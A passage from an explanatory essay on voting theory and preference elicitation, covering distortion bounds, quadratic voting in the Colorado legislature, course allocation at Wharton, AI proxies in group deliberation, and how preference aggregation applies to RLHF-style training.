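The council could instead ask people a few questions about strength of preference. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) shows that asking each voter for the value of their first choice reduces the distortion from order *m*² to order *m*, without any lottery. Asking about each voter's top three choices guarantees a distortion of at most 1 + (*m* − 1)/3, or 4 for ten options. If the number of questions per voter grows in proportion to (log *m*)², the distortion stays below a fixed limit however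 many options there are. The questions can be as simple as "Is the bridge worth at least twice as much to you as the ferry?", and rough answers are good enough. These results suggest that a little information about strength of preference can greatly reduce distortion, though they assume that people answer honestly.

### When people prefer whatever is nearest

For some decisions, rankings do much better. Suppose people prefer the option closest to them, either on a map or in political opinion. Researchers call this the metric model. Distortion is then the total distance from everyone to the chosen option, divided by the smallest total distance for any available option.

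When a vote is tied, choosing the worse option can triple the total distance people travel. Imagine a 2 km road with a possible clinic site at each end. Fifty people live near the middle, just on the western side, and 50 live right beside the eastern site. Everyone votes for the nearer site, so each gets 50 votes. If the council chooses the western site, people travel 50 × 1 + 50 × 2 = 150 km in total, compared with 50 km for the eastern site.

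The worst-case loss is much smaller in this model because it need not grow with the number of options. Suppose a majority of the *n* people prefers option *a* to option *b*, and the two options are a distance *D* apart. Everyone in the majority must be at least *D*/2 from *b*, because otherwise *b* would be nearer to them than *a*. The total distance from everyone to *b* is therefore at least *nD*/4. Choosing *a* instead adds no distance for the majority and at most *D* for each person in the minority, or at most *nD*/2 in total. That increase is at most twice the total distance to *b*, so the total distance to *a* is at most three times the total distance to *b*.

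An option that beats every other by a majority therefore has a distortion of at most 3. Sometimes no such option exists, because majority preferences form a cycle. In 2015 Anshelevich and colleagues proved that Copeland's rule, which chooses the option that wins the most pairwise votes, has a distortion of 5, and conjectured that some rule could achieve 3. Kamesh Munagala and Kangning Wang found a rule with a distortion of 4.236 in 2019, and Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah found one that achieves 3 in 2020.

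Plurality veto, a later rule with the same guarantee, is simple enough to use in a village hall. Each voter gives a point to their favourite option. The voters then take turns removing a point from the option they like least among those that still have points, and the last option left wins. The three neighbours each have a different favourite, so the bridge, the ferry and "neither" start with one point each. Marta removes the point from "neither", Owen removes the point from the bridge, and the ferry wins.

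A factor of 3 can hide a larger loss than it suggests, because the ratio includes distance that no decision could avoid. We can model the original bridge vote by placing the bridge and no bridge 40 apart. Marta stands at the bridge. Owen and Ruth each stand near the middle, 17.5 from no bridge and 22.5 from the bridge, so each still prefers no bridge by 5. The total distance is 40 + 17.5 + 17.5 = 75 without the bridge and 22.5 + 22.5 = 45 with it. The ratio is only 1.67, although the village loses the entire gain of 30 by not building.

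### How much can a lottery help here?

In the clinic example, a coin toss would average 100 km of travel, twice the minimum. No lottery can guarantee a ratio below 2, and for years it was unclear whether any lottery could do much better than 3. Choosing a random voter's favourite guarantees only 3 − 2/*n*, which is barely below 3 in a large election.

Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier*, lowered the guarantee to 2.753 by mixing two rules. The first is based on a game in which two players each name an option and a random voter says which is better. It chooses the winner by a lottery that no opponent in this game can expect to beat. This works badly in some elections, but the second rule, which starts from voters' favourites, works well in those elections, so a mixture is safer than either rule alone.

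Nobody improved on that for three years. In August 2026, *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (Frank, 2026) lowered the bound to 2.5 by combining the same game in equal parts with a version of the veto procedure. Another researcher found the same bound independently. *Draw, Then Draw* (Shah, 2026) then lowered it to 2.1441. In September, *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) reached 2.1248 with a single lottery based on a more general game. The main ideas in its analysis came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra models. Since no lottery can guarantee less than 2.11264, the question is nearly settled.

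Voters might not accept such a lottery, particularly if it gives some chance to an option that most people find intolerable. Simpler lotteries may be easier to defend. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the council could publish a short list and draw the winner from it with equal chances. The list's length doesn't depend on the number of voters or options, and the guarantee is still slightly below 3. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) gets below 3 with a lottery between two candidates.

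All these results use complete rankings. Suppose the council knows only what share of voters prefers each option to each other one. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (Lin and Wang, 2026) shows that the best guarantee without a lottery is then between 3.1828 and 3.8284. With a lottery, it is 3. Discarding who ranked what therefore weakens the guarantee modestly.

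### What voters' mistakes can show

So far we have assumed that people always rank the better option higher, even if they barely care. In practice, someone who is nearly indifferent may well put two options in the wrong order, and someone who cares a great deal is unlikely to. A common model makes the probability that a person ranks *x* above *y*

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)))),

where *u* is the person's utility, between 0 and 1, and β measures how reliable people are. If β is 5, a person whose utilities differ by 1 gets the order right 99% of the time, and a person whose utilities differ by 0.1 gets it right only 62% of the time.

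These mistakes reveal how strongly people feel. Suppose half of a large population slightly prefers the playground, by 0.1, and the other half strongly prefers the shelter, by 1. The vote would be tied if nobody made mistakes. But the playground's supporters make more of them, so the shelter gets votes from 99% of its own supporters and 38% of the playground's, or about 69% overall.

Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, show how much this changes the comparison between voting rules. In very large elections, the Borda count and Copeland's rule both have a distortion of at most

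β × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 5.1 when β is 5, however many options there are. Plurality can be off by a factor of about 49 with 100 options, because it still lets similar options split the vote. Plurality veto also gets worse as options multiply. These rankings of the rules are much closer to what most students of voting would expect than the old worst cases were.

But the result depends on mistakes being a sign of indifference. If people vote wrongly because a leaflet misled them, their mistakes don't show how much they care. If everyone is very careful, β is large and the guarantee becomes weak again.

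### Training AI on other people's comparisons

The same model describes how companies train the large language models behind chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers and say which is better. The developers fit a single scoring system to all the comparisons, as if one person had made them. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly without moving too far from its original behaviour.

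Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study disagreement among users in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every possible answer, and that users' comparisons follow the error formula above. A user may make only one comparison. The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility any permitted model could give users, divided by the average utility the method achieves.

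Even unlimited comparisons don't solve the problem if each user makes only one. Suppose β is 5 and two answers each win half the time. Perhaps 32% of users prefer the first answer by 1, and the other 68% prefer the second by only 0.2. The first answer is then better on average. If these preferences were reversed, the second would be better on average, but each answer would still win half the time. The developers therefore can't tell from the results which answer is better.

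Gölz and colleagues compared RLHF with two alternatives. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate scoring system but gives the same result as RLHF in their model. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) uses the voting game described above to look for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture can beat on average.

| Method | Distortion if the model can change freely | Distortion if it must stay close to the original |
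|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |
| NLHF | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about β | can grow exponentially with β, or have no limit |

When the model can change freely, RLHF amounts to the Borda count, so by Alipour and Goyal's formula its distortion is also at most about β. The methods then differ by only a factor of two. The gap is much larger when the model must stay close to its original behaviour, as in ordinary practice. Unlike NLHF's guarantee, RLHF's worst-case distortion also depends on which pairs of answers people compare.

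This is a good theoretical argument for NLHF, and it makes RLHF's assumption of a single typical user look risky. But the bounds are for the worst possible populations and apply to each question to the chatbot separately. They don't measure how dissatisfied the users of any actual model are.

### Letting people mark strong preferences

Voters can show directly on a ballot how strongly they care, without giving numbers. In one proposed design, they rank the options and may add a mark between two neighbouring options to show that they much prefer the higher one. Marta could add a mark between the bridge and the ferry, and Owen could leave his ballot unmarked.

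*Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) studies this ballot in the metric model. Suppose a mark means that the preferred option is at most half as far away as the next one. In the clinic example, everyone next to the eastern site would mark their ballots and nobody in the middle would, so the council would know which site to choose.

If marking is compulsory whenever the gap is large enough, the distortion can fall below 3, especially when most voters have a clear gap near the top of their lists. But no rule without a lottery can guarantee a distortion below 2 for two options or 2.88 for ten, and this limit approaches 3 as options are added. If marking is voluntary, the guarantee stays at 3 because voters might not mark anything. Marks can still help when voters do use them. With ten options, a rule that ignores the marks can do about 2.8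 times worse than necessary.

The bigger problem is that people can mark a preference as strong without giving anything up. Owen could mark a strong preference for no bridge, just as he could claim a stake of 40 in a weighted vote. If everybody marks everything, the council learns no more than it would from plain rankings. The marks would be informative only if people had to give something up to use them.

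### A price that rises with each vote

Quadratic voting charges people for votes. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4, three cost 9, and *n* votes cost *n*². On the footbridge, Marta might cast 8 votes in favour for 64 credits, while Owen and Ruth each cast 1 vote against for 1 credit. The total is

8 − 1 − 1 = 6,

so the council builds the bridge. Marta's stake is eight times Owen's, and so is her number of votes.

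Suppose a credit costs 0.1 in money and each neighbour believes that one more vote would change the chance of the bridge by 4 percentage points. A vote is worth 40 × 0.04 = 1.6 to Marta, or 16 credits. Her eighth vote costs 64 − 49 = 15 credits and her ninth would cost 17, so she stops at eight. A vote is worth only 2 credits to Owen. His first costs 1 and his second would cost 3, so he buys one.

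More generally, someone with a stake of *u* who thinks each vote changes the outcome with probability *p* chooses the number of votes *v* that maximises

*puv* − *cv*²,

where *c* is the price of a credit. The best choice is *v* = *pu*/(2*c*). If *p* and *c* are the same for everyone, votes are proportional to stakes, and adding up the votes gives the same decision as adding up the stakes. The square matters because it makes the cost of one more vote rise in proportion to the votes already bought. If *n* votes cost *n*³, someone with eight times the stake would buy only 2.8 times as many votes. If every vote cost the same, the people who cared most would buy as many as they could afford and everyone else would buy none.

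*Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) describes a theorem by Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl that the quadratic price is the only one that always works in this way. The theorem assumes that everyone agrees on how likely one more vote is to change the result, and treats that chance as fixed. This is plausible in a large election but not among three neighbours. If Marta knew the others would cast one vote each, she would buy three votes for 9 credits and win. Owen and Ruth might expect this and buy more votes. The Clarke tax gives people a reason to be honest even in a group of three, but each person's tax depends on what everyone else reported, whereas quadratic voting needs only a short list of vote prices.

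*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes research on quadratic voting in groups whose members want the same thing but know different amounts about which proposal is good. In such groups, the rising price of extra votes can push better-informed voters towards abstaining, and quadratic voting can do worse than selling votes at a constant price.

### Should people pay with money or credits?

If people pay for votes with money, the result depends on who has it. Suppose losing a unit of money hurts Ruth four times as much as it hurts Owen. If a decision matters equally to their lives, she will buy only a quarter as many votes as he does. Making the price the square of the number of votes limits Owen's advantage but doesn't remove it. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026), which is about online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens, gives an example in which a member with 100 times as many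 tokens as another gets ten times as many votes.

Most trials have therefore given everyone the same number of credits, which are worth nothing outside the vote. This works only if there are several decisions, so that spending credits on one leaves fewer for the others. Suppose the village votes on the bridge and a bus shelter, and everybody has 100 credits. The bridge is worth 40 to Marta and the shelter 30. She casts 8 votes for the bridge and 6 for the shelter, using all 64 + 36 = 100 of her credits. The bridge is worth −5 to Owen and the shelter 3.75. His stakes are in the same proportion as Marta's, so he casts 8 votes against the bridge and 6 for the shelter.

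Owen's 8 votes now cancel Marta's, although her stake is eight times as large. Equal credits show how much each person cares about one decision compared with others on the same ballot, but not who cares more overall. This is much like assuming that everyone's utilities add up to 1. It is reasonable for a body whose members are supposed to have equal influence, such as a legislature, but less so for a village where one person badly needs a bridge and the others don't much mind either way.

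### Quadratic voting in Colorado

The best-known trial took place in the Colorado House of Representatives in 2019. The Colorado Sun (2019) reported that more than 100 bills, costing over $120 million in total, were competing for $40 million. The year before, each House Democrat had 15 votes to give to 15 bills, which produced what Representative Chris Hansen called a "big blob" of bills with similar vote totals. This time the Democrats used quadratic voting, anonymously and on computers, with help from an organisation Weyl had co-founded.

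The new ballot produced a clear order, with a bill on the gender pay gap first and health care bills in five of the top ten places. Members gave some extra votes to their own favourites but didn't spend all their credits on them. Hansen said, "we got a better signal with less noise", but added that many of the bills would undoubtedly have received money under any procedure. Party leaders still made the final decisions and funded some bills that had ranked low. Hansen thought members had deliberately withheld credits from certain major bills because they expected those to pass anyway. If so, some bills scored low even though members wanted them.

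The state's Senate Democrats ranked their favourite bills instead, because they were worried about computer problems. Senator Rachel Zenzinger thought ranking was more straightforward and led to a similar outcome. The comparison wasn't a fair test of either method, because the two chambers had different members and House Democrats mostly chose bills from their own chamber, possibly because they knew less about the Senate's. Still, it suggests that any ballot that let members put bills in order might have produced much of the improvement on 2018.

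The method spread anyway. According to *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*, RadicalxChange's own account, state agencies tried it in 2020, starting with a practice vote on favourite sports teams. A group of ten public and private bodies used it to choose among 19 proposals on mental health and addiction. The group strongly supported creating a new state agency, which the governor then backed. In 2021 Democrats in both chambers used it for more than 80 bills competing for $50 million, and Senate Republicans joined in 2022. RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature* reports that the results were always advisory and leaders sometimes overruled them.

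The practice ended in that form because the votes were anonymous. Hansen believed anonymity let members vote for what they really wanted, free from political pressure. In July 2023 a group called the Public Trust Institute and a local resident sued, arguing that voters had a right to know how their representatives had ranked the bills. In January 2024 the Denver District Court found, in its *Order re: Determination of Questions of Law* (2024), that quadratic voting was lawful and useful in itself, but that the votes counted as a meeting under the state's open meetings law. KUNC's *Judge orders Colorado lawmakers to stop using secret ballot system* (2024) reports that the judge also called them a secret ballot, which the law forbids. The court banned only the version that broke the law, as the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Lawmakers’ use of anonymous ‘quadratic voting’ system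 violates Colorado’s open meetings law* (2024) explains, so legislators could in principle continue with open ballots.

Mill's argument for public voting is strongest for legislators, so it supports the ruling. But open ballots would change what the credits measure, because a member who publicly spends 64 credits on a popular bill may be showing constituents, rather than colleagues, how much they care about it.

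Evidence from more controlled trials is thin. *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024) compared quadratic voting with ranking among people deciding how an AI model should analyse political videos. Some groups had equal voting power and others had a 20/80 split, with about 30 people in each quadratic group. Average ratings of the process differed little, from 3.89 to 4.17 out of 5. The researchers report that quadratic voting with equal power increased people's trust in the decisions. But satisfaction and trust don't show whether the group chose the option that mattered most to its members, which is what quadratic voting is supposed to achieve.

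### Splitting votes among friends

The rising price also gives voters a reason to share credits. Marta's 64 credits buy 8 votes if she spends them herself. If she gives 16 credits each to four friends who don't care about the bridge, they can buy 4 votes each, or 16 in total. Splitting the same credits evenly among *n* people multiplies the votes by √*n*.

People who can open several accounts can gain extra votes without the help of friends. *Concave is the New Linear* points out that Lalley and Weyl's result depends on each person having only one account, and that in many online organisations nobody can check this. Someone who splits their tokens over 100 accounts gets ten times as many votes. Bribery may also be a greater danger than under ordinary rules, since *Toward Web 4.0* reports calculations in which quadratic voting resisted it less well than voting at a constant price per vote.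 A legislature knows who its members are, and a secret ballot makes it hard to check whether a friend kept a promise. But the Colorado ruling shows that a legislature may not be allowed to combine quadratic voting with secrecy.

Quadratic funding applies the same idea to donations. People give money to projects they like, and a sponsor tops up each project until its total equals the square of the sum of the square roots of the donations. If Marta, Owen and Ruth each gave 10 towards the footbridge, it would receive

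(√10 + √10 + √10)² = 90,

which is exactly what it costs. The neighbours would pay 30 and the sponsor 60. A single donation of 30 would get nothing from the sponsor, so the formula rewards projects that many people support. This is meant to counteract free riding, because each neighbour's donation now brings in extra money from outside. But if Owen gave 30 to a project that only he wanted, and did so under three different names, that project would receive 90 too.

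## Do people know their own preferences well enough to report them?

Before Owen can decide how many votes to buy, he has to know how much he would lose if the bridge were built. He puts his loss at 5, but he has never slept beside a footbridge. If he spent a week at his cousin's house, where people walk past the window all night, he might learn that his loss would be nearer 2, or 15. Without that experience, he may honestly give the council a wrong figure, and rules that make lying unprofitable can't correct that mistake.

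### The cost of finding out

Owen may have good reason not to bother. In an election with thousands of voters, his vote almost certainly won't decide the result, so a week of bad sleep would gain him nothing. If he did vote more wisely, most of the benefit would go to other people.

Ignorance can also make people vote against their own best guess. Suppose a villager slightly favours a plan but knows little about it. Her vote matters only if the others are evenly split. If she expects a good plan to win easily, an even split is evidence against the plan, so she should vote against it. Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025) point out in *Eliciting Informed Preferences* that the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism and quadratic voting don't solve these problems either.

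Asking ill-informed people what something is worth to them can be worse than not asking. Economists often ask using the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method. Each person states the most they would pay, somebody draws a price at random, and everyone whose figure is at least that high buys at that price. Honesty is the best strategy, as in a second-price auction, because your figure affects whether you buy but not the price.

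Suppose the council uses this method to find out what an Italian course is worth to the villagers, on average. It is worth 90 to half of them and nothing to the rest, but nobody knows which half they are in. Everyone attends a free taster lesson. The lesson is equally likely to be an easy one, which everybody enjoys, or a typical one, which only the people who would benefit from the course enjoy. The villagers can't tell which they got. Someone who enjoyed the lesson has a two-in-three chance of benefiting from the course, so she reports 60. Someone who didn't enjoy it reports 0.

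| | Easy taster | Typical taster |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 60 from everyone | 60 from half, 0 from half |
| Average report | 60 | 30 |
| True average value | 45 | 45 |

If the council had asked nobody and guessed 45, it would have been right both times. The villagers could find out for certain what the course is worth to them, but none of them will if doing so takes more than 90 worth of time and trouble. This example follows one that Camara and colleagues use to show that the method can fail even when everyone is honest.

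### Betting on other people's answers

Their solution adds a first stage, in which people predict the average of everyone else's reports and the organiser pays them for accuracy. They then report their own values as before. The payment rule must make an honest prediction each person's best choice, as a fixed sum minus the square of the error does.

Paying people to predict their neighbours' reports can lead them to investigate their own values. A villager who enjoyed the taster and then finds out that the course is worthless to her can work out that the lesson was easy and that the others are probably reporting 60 too. If nobody else has investigated, learning her own value reduces the average squared error of her prediction from 200 to 150. That reduction is worth only 50 to her at a payment of 1 per point, but 500 at 10 per point, which may well cover the cost of investigating.

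As more villagers investigate, the average report depends less on the taster, and further investigation becomes less useful. Camara and colleagues prove that, in at least one equilibrium, people keep learning until their mistakes are almost unrelated to one another. The mistakes then cancel out in a large group, as they did when 100 villagers misjudged a project independently.

The method has several limits, all proved or acknowledged in the paper. It can have a bad equilibrium in which nobody learns anything, because everyone gives the same uninformed figure and that figure is easy to predict. No mechanism can rule this out in every case. Even then, the estimate from a large group is at least as good as the best guess the organiser could have made by knowing what people believed at the start.

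The guarantee also covers only the average. Suppose the council wants to know how many people would pay 60 for the course. Half would pay if it is worth 90 to half the villagers and nothing to the rest, but nobody would if it is worth 45 to everyone. Villagers who have learned nothing report 45 in both cases, and if their values are unrelated, predicting other people's answers gives them no reason to learn more. For questions like this, no mechanism can guarantee that every equilibrium does at least as well as the best initial guess.

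In a version for voting, the members of a citizens' assembly predict the vote share and then vote. The payments reward only good predictions, so nobody can buy votes. But this simple version assumes that everyone has an equal stake. If stakes differ, as they do for the three neighbours, the method also has to charge people for influence. All the guarantees require very large groups. They also require payments with no upper limit, because the organiser doesn't know how hard it is for people to learn their own preferences. Nobody has yet tried the method on real people, who may not see the link between predicting others and understanding themselves.

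### Choosing courses at Wharton

People who have thought about what they want may still struggle to report it. Business students choosing a timetable care about combinations of courses, and even 25 courses form 53,130 sets of five, more than anyone will rank. In *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, Budish and Kessler (2016) tested whether students at the Wharton School in Pennsylvania could report their preferences well enough for a new course allocation system to work.

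The system gives students nearly equal budgets of artificial money. A computer looks for course prices at which the available places are roughly filled when each student gets the best schedule she can afford. It works out which schedule is best for her from a form on which she gives each course a value of up to 100. She can also adjust the value of a pair of courses if she particularly wants, or doesn't want, to take both.

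The researchers had 132 students fill in the form for real Wharton courses. They then showed the students pairs of complete schedules and asked which they preferred. They treated these choices as the truth and checked the forms against them. The forms correctly predicted 84% of the choices, and 92% when a student strongly preferred one schedule. Three quarters of the students contradicted their form at least once, but large contradictions were rare.

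Students found it harder to report how strongly they preferred courses than to rank them. The ranking alone shows that a schedule containing a student's 1st, 3rd, 5th, 7th and 9th favourite courses is better than one containing the 2nd, 4th, 6th, 8th and 10th. Comparing the 1st, 2nd, 8th, 9th and 10th with the 3rd to 7th requires knowing how much the student values each course. Contradictions were 21 percentage points more likely in the second kind of comparison, although these choices were probably harder anyway. Students also made few adjustments for pairs of courses, and the typical student made none. Both findings are a reason for caution about procedures that rely on strength of preference, including quadratic voting.

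The new system still did slightly better than Wharton's existing auction, in which students bid with points. When students compared their schedules from the two systems, 56 consistently preferred the new one and 42 the old one. That margin could be due to chance, but the new system also won in six of the eight sessions and tied in the other two. It also left fewer students envying someone else's schedule. If students had reported their preferences accurately, the new system would have won by 79 to 35, so reporting mistakes removed much of its advantage.

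Wharton introduced the system in 2013. The share of students who called course allocation effective rose from 24% to 53%, and the share who thought it fair rose from 28% to 65%. Surveys taken a year apart don't prove that the new system caused the change. Budish also later became a director and part-owner of a company that Wharton set up to commercialize the technology. The laboratory choices had no real consequences, which probably made students less careful. But that should have made the new system's benefits harder to detect, so the conclusion that imperfect reports can be good enough seems sound.

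### Help with putting preferences into words

A good adviser could have helped these students by asking about early mornings or overlapping subjects. This preserves the division of labour as long as the adviser only helps a student fill in her own form and has no say in who gets which course. A questionnaire can provide some of the same help. One later version of the Wharton system asks students to choose between pairs of schedules and learns from their answers. In simulations, 20 such questions raised the value of students' schedules by 14.2%.

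Language models may be able to reduce the effort further. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a student writes one paragraph about what she wants, and a language model uses it to answer the comparison questions for her. The model was right at least 71% of the time, and the schedules improved by 19.3%. Its answers can be useful even if up to 29% are wrong, because it can answer any number of questions and its random mistakes tend to cancel out.

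Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, found something similar for auctions of six items in which bidders cared about combinations. A language model that began with an open question needed two exchanges with each bidder to reach 75% of the highest possible total value, while a conventional questioning method needed about ten. The conventional method was slightly quicker at learning a bidder's values exactly. These results are compatible with the proof that dividing 30 fields perfectly can take a billion numbers, because the bidders' wishes could be described in a few sentences.

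In both experiments, language models played the students and bidders instead of real people. The course experiment also assumed that every course had unlimited places, and the auction experiment assumed that bidders told their proxies the truth. A language model may be unusually good at understanding a paragraph that another language model wrote. And if the same language model advises every student, the mistakes won't cancel out if it misreads them all in the same way, for example by taking a mild dislike of mornings too seriously. Separate proxies would then have the same weakness as a central model of everyone's values.

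In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 Americans to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The participants later made 13 new choices. An agent that saw only a person's instructions correctly predicted 71% of these, and an agent that saw only the earlier choices predicted 74%. An agent that saw only two of the earlier choices predicted as well as one that saw the instructions.

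The difference is small, but it suggests that people don't have to explain their preferences for someone else to act on them. The problem was partly how people wrote their instructions, since instructions that an AI wrote worked about as well as the choices. About half of people were easier to predict from their choices and a quarter from their instructions, with no difference for the rest. Participants did no better than chance at picking which of the two agents predicted them better, so we can't simply let people decide which kind of help they need. Choices between lotteries are also a narrow test. An agent could learn little from Owen's past choices about how he would feel about a bridge, because he has never chosen anything like it.

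### When an AI agent argues for someone

When a proxy joins a discussion instead of only filling in a form, both its answers and its manner can affect the result. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that interview a person and then argue for that person's views in a group. The group had to divide a budget among four aims in AI safety policy, and another AI wrote the final decision.

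In 5,947 discussions on behalf of simulated people, agents moved the budget further towards their person's wishes when they were instructed to write at greater length or to be less cooperative. Speaking later, stating the desired figures and running on one particular company's model also helped. None of these factors means that a person has a greater need or a better argument. If Marta's agent is brief and polite and Owen's is long-winded and stubborn, the council may decide against the bridge for that reason alone. People may also be strategic about what they reveal to such representatives, a problem that *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) analyses.

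The researchers then had 746 Americans try three procedures. On a scale of 1 to 10, participants gave an average of 7.6 to joining the discussion themselves, 6.9 to having an agent represent them, and 6.1 to giving their views to a single AI that made the decision. They rated the first two about equally fair. Most agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt that it had been "steamrolled". Eighty percent were at least moderately worried about manipulation. In all three procedures the other members of the group were AI agents, so the ratings don't show how people would feel about using agents instead of talking to their neighbours. When the researchers asked about that, participants were evenly split.

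Taking part also changed what people wanted. Participants' preferred budgets moved by 15.4 percentage points on average when they joined the discussion and by 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. An agent that relies on an interview from before the discussion may therefore defend a view that the person it represents would have given up.

### Can we learn people's values first and combine them later?

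*Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) describes three steps that some AI researchers propose for finding the values a machine should follow. Researchers first identify which values matter in a situation, such as health and sustainability when choosing food. They then estimate how each person ranks those values. Finally, they combine the rankings into one that represents the group.

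Unlike an ordinary vote, this combines the values behind people's preferences instead of the preferences themselves. One possible use is participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget. Only about 6.5% of Parisians took part in 2023. Abia and colleagues suggest that a model of the whole population's values could account for the views of those who don't vote.

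But people can agree on a value and disagree about what it requires. Abia and colleagues give the example of two people who both put security first, but one wants more citizens to own guns and the other wants strict gun control. A combined ranking would put security first and leave the dispute unresolved. If the method also averages their ideas of security, the result may suit neither. A vote on the gun law would at least have shown that they disagree. Abia and colleagues recognise this problem, and suggest that researchers might choose the combined ranking that leads to practical decisions closest to those people's own rankings would produce. This last step would then still depend on predicting people's preferences.

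The rule for combining reports also determines what is worth finding out. Under majority rule, Owen only needs to know whether the bridge would make him better or worse off, so the week at his cousin's house is useful only if he is unsure about that. If the council weights votes by stakes, the difference between 5 and 15 also matters.

An organiser may even have a reason not to ask people for their full preferences. *Visibly Fair Mechanisms* (Bó, Caspari and Khanna, 2026) describes how India assigns senior civil servants to states. Officers used to choose roughly in order of their exam results, and many ended up near home, which the government thought was bad for national unity. Since 2017, officers have ranked the states within each of five zones and ranked the zones separately, so they can't say whether they prefer a particular state in one zone to a particular state in another. The government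 can therefore spread officers around the country, and nobody can show from the forms that a lower-ranked officer got a state that a higher-ranked officer preferred to their own.

Bó and colleagues call such a system visibly fair, meaning that no unfairness appears in the preferences it collects. In their simulations, merging zones so that the form collected more comparisons made officers substantially better off on average. They also prove that, with some kinds of regional limits, no fixed form can both keep the system visibly fair and guarantee assignments that can't be improved for some officers without hurting others. The government's aim may be good, but the form hides the conflict between that aim and the officers' wishes without resolving it.

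Someone who designs a way of learning what people want also has to think about how those preferences will be combined. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining many people's views moves moral choices elsewhere, often where they are hard to see, rather than removing the need for them.

### Talking before voting

The neighbours could also learn what they want by talking to one another. The council could still count their votes without listening to the discussion. When Ruth's fear of boats made her rank the ferry last, the majority's preferences formed a cycle. Suppose Owen tells her that the ferry runs along a cable through waist-deep water, and she moves it back above the bridge. The neighbours' preferences are then single-peaked again, meaning they fit along a single line, and the ferry beats both alternatives.

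There is some evidence that discussion has this effect. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing papers, talks in small groups with a moderator and questions experts. In a 2013 paper, Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean compared people's rankings before and after several such polls. After the discussions, a larger share of participants had rankings that fitted a single line. The change was greater on issues that had received less public attention, and among people who seemed to have learned more. Participants didn't generally come to agree about which option was best. The briefing papers may have contributed as much to the change as the conversations did, and people who have argued about the same issue for years may have less to learn from either.

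Discussion can also help when nobody changes their mind, by showing who cares more. Munagala, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *Deliberation via Matching*, propose pairing people who disagree and asking each pair for a joint verdict. The tied vote on the clinic gives 50 pairs, each with one person from the middle of the road and one who lives beside the eastern site. The person from the middle would walk about 1 km to either site, and the other would walk 2 km to the western site and almost nothing to the eastern one. Their combined walk would be about 3 km to the western site or 1 km to the eastern one, so all 50 pairs choose the eastern site.

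With two options, this reduces the worst-case distortion from 3 to 2. With more options, Munagala and colleagues achieve a distortion of 3 using only the results of comparisons between two options. No rule without lotteries can do this from votes alone. In a large population, the organisers can use a random sample, so hardly anyone has to take part in more than one conversation.

Slightly larger groups can do better. Goel, Goyal and Munagala (2025), in *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation*, show that random groups of three, each comparing two options, lower the distortion to 2.78. The distortion approaches 1 as groups grow, however many options there are. These results require each group to compare only two options. If groups can name any option, each may choose one that suits its own members and hardly anyone else, and the distortion stays at 3. Very large groups aren't practical,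 though. Goel and colleagues cite psychological research in which pressure to conform appears in groups of about five, and people become less candid in groups of more than eight.

These results assume that whoever cares less gives way. That is plausible between neighbours who like each other, and it fits Marta and Owen well. But a confident speaker may win against someone with much more at stake, just as the long-winded agents gained influence for reasons unrelated to need. Goel and colleagues find that their guarantees get worse when people's willingness to change their position depends less on how strongly they feel. The theory therefore shows only what discussion could achieve under good conditions.

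### Statements that everyone can accept

AI can also write down what a group has in common. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described the "Habermas Machine", named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach agreement through reasoned discussion. It drafts possible group statements from participants' written opinions and revises them after participants criticise them. To choose among its drafts, it predicts how each participant would rank them and applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings. Anthis and colleagues report that participants often preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

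This result is useful for mediation, but people can like the same statement without agreeing on what to do. "The village should make it easier to cross the river while respecting residents' peace and quiet" might please all three neighbours, but the council still wouldn't know whether to build the bridge. A mediator, human or artificial, can win approval by leaving out whatever people disagree about.

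Anthis and colleagues ran into this problem in their early work, when they had AI agents representing simulated people write policies for governing large groups of AI systems. The agents agreed so readily that all 1,000 discussions ended at the first opportunity. Language models may be more agreeable than people, but the task also made agreement easy, because a written policy can include something for everyone. Disagreement persisted only when the researchers had the agents divide a fixed budget instead, where more money for one aim meant less for another.

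## What if people agree on a choice for conflicting reasons?

Agreement can mislead even when the proposal is specific. People may all want a bridge, for example, but for conflicting reasons. Few economists question the Pareto principle, which says that society should share any unanimous preference. Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that it is much too broad. He wrote the paper in 1997, and it influenced other researchers for years before a journal published it.

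### A bridge to a richer country

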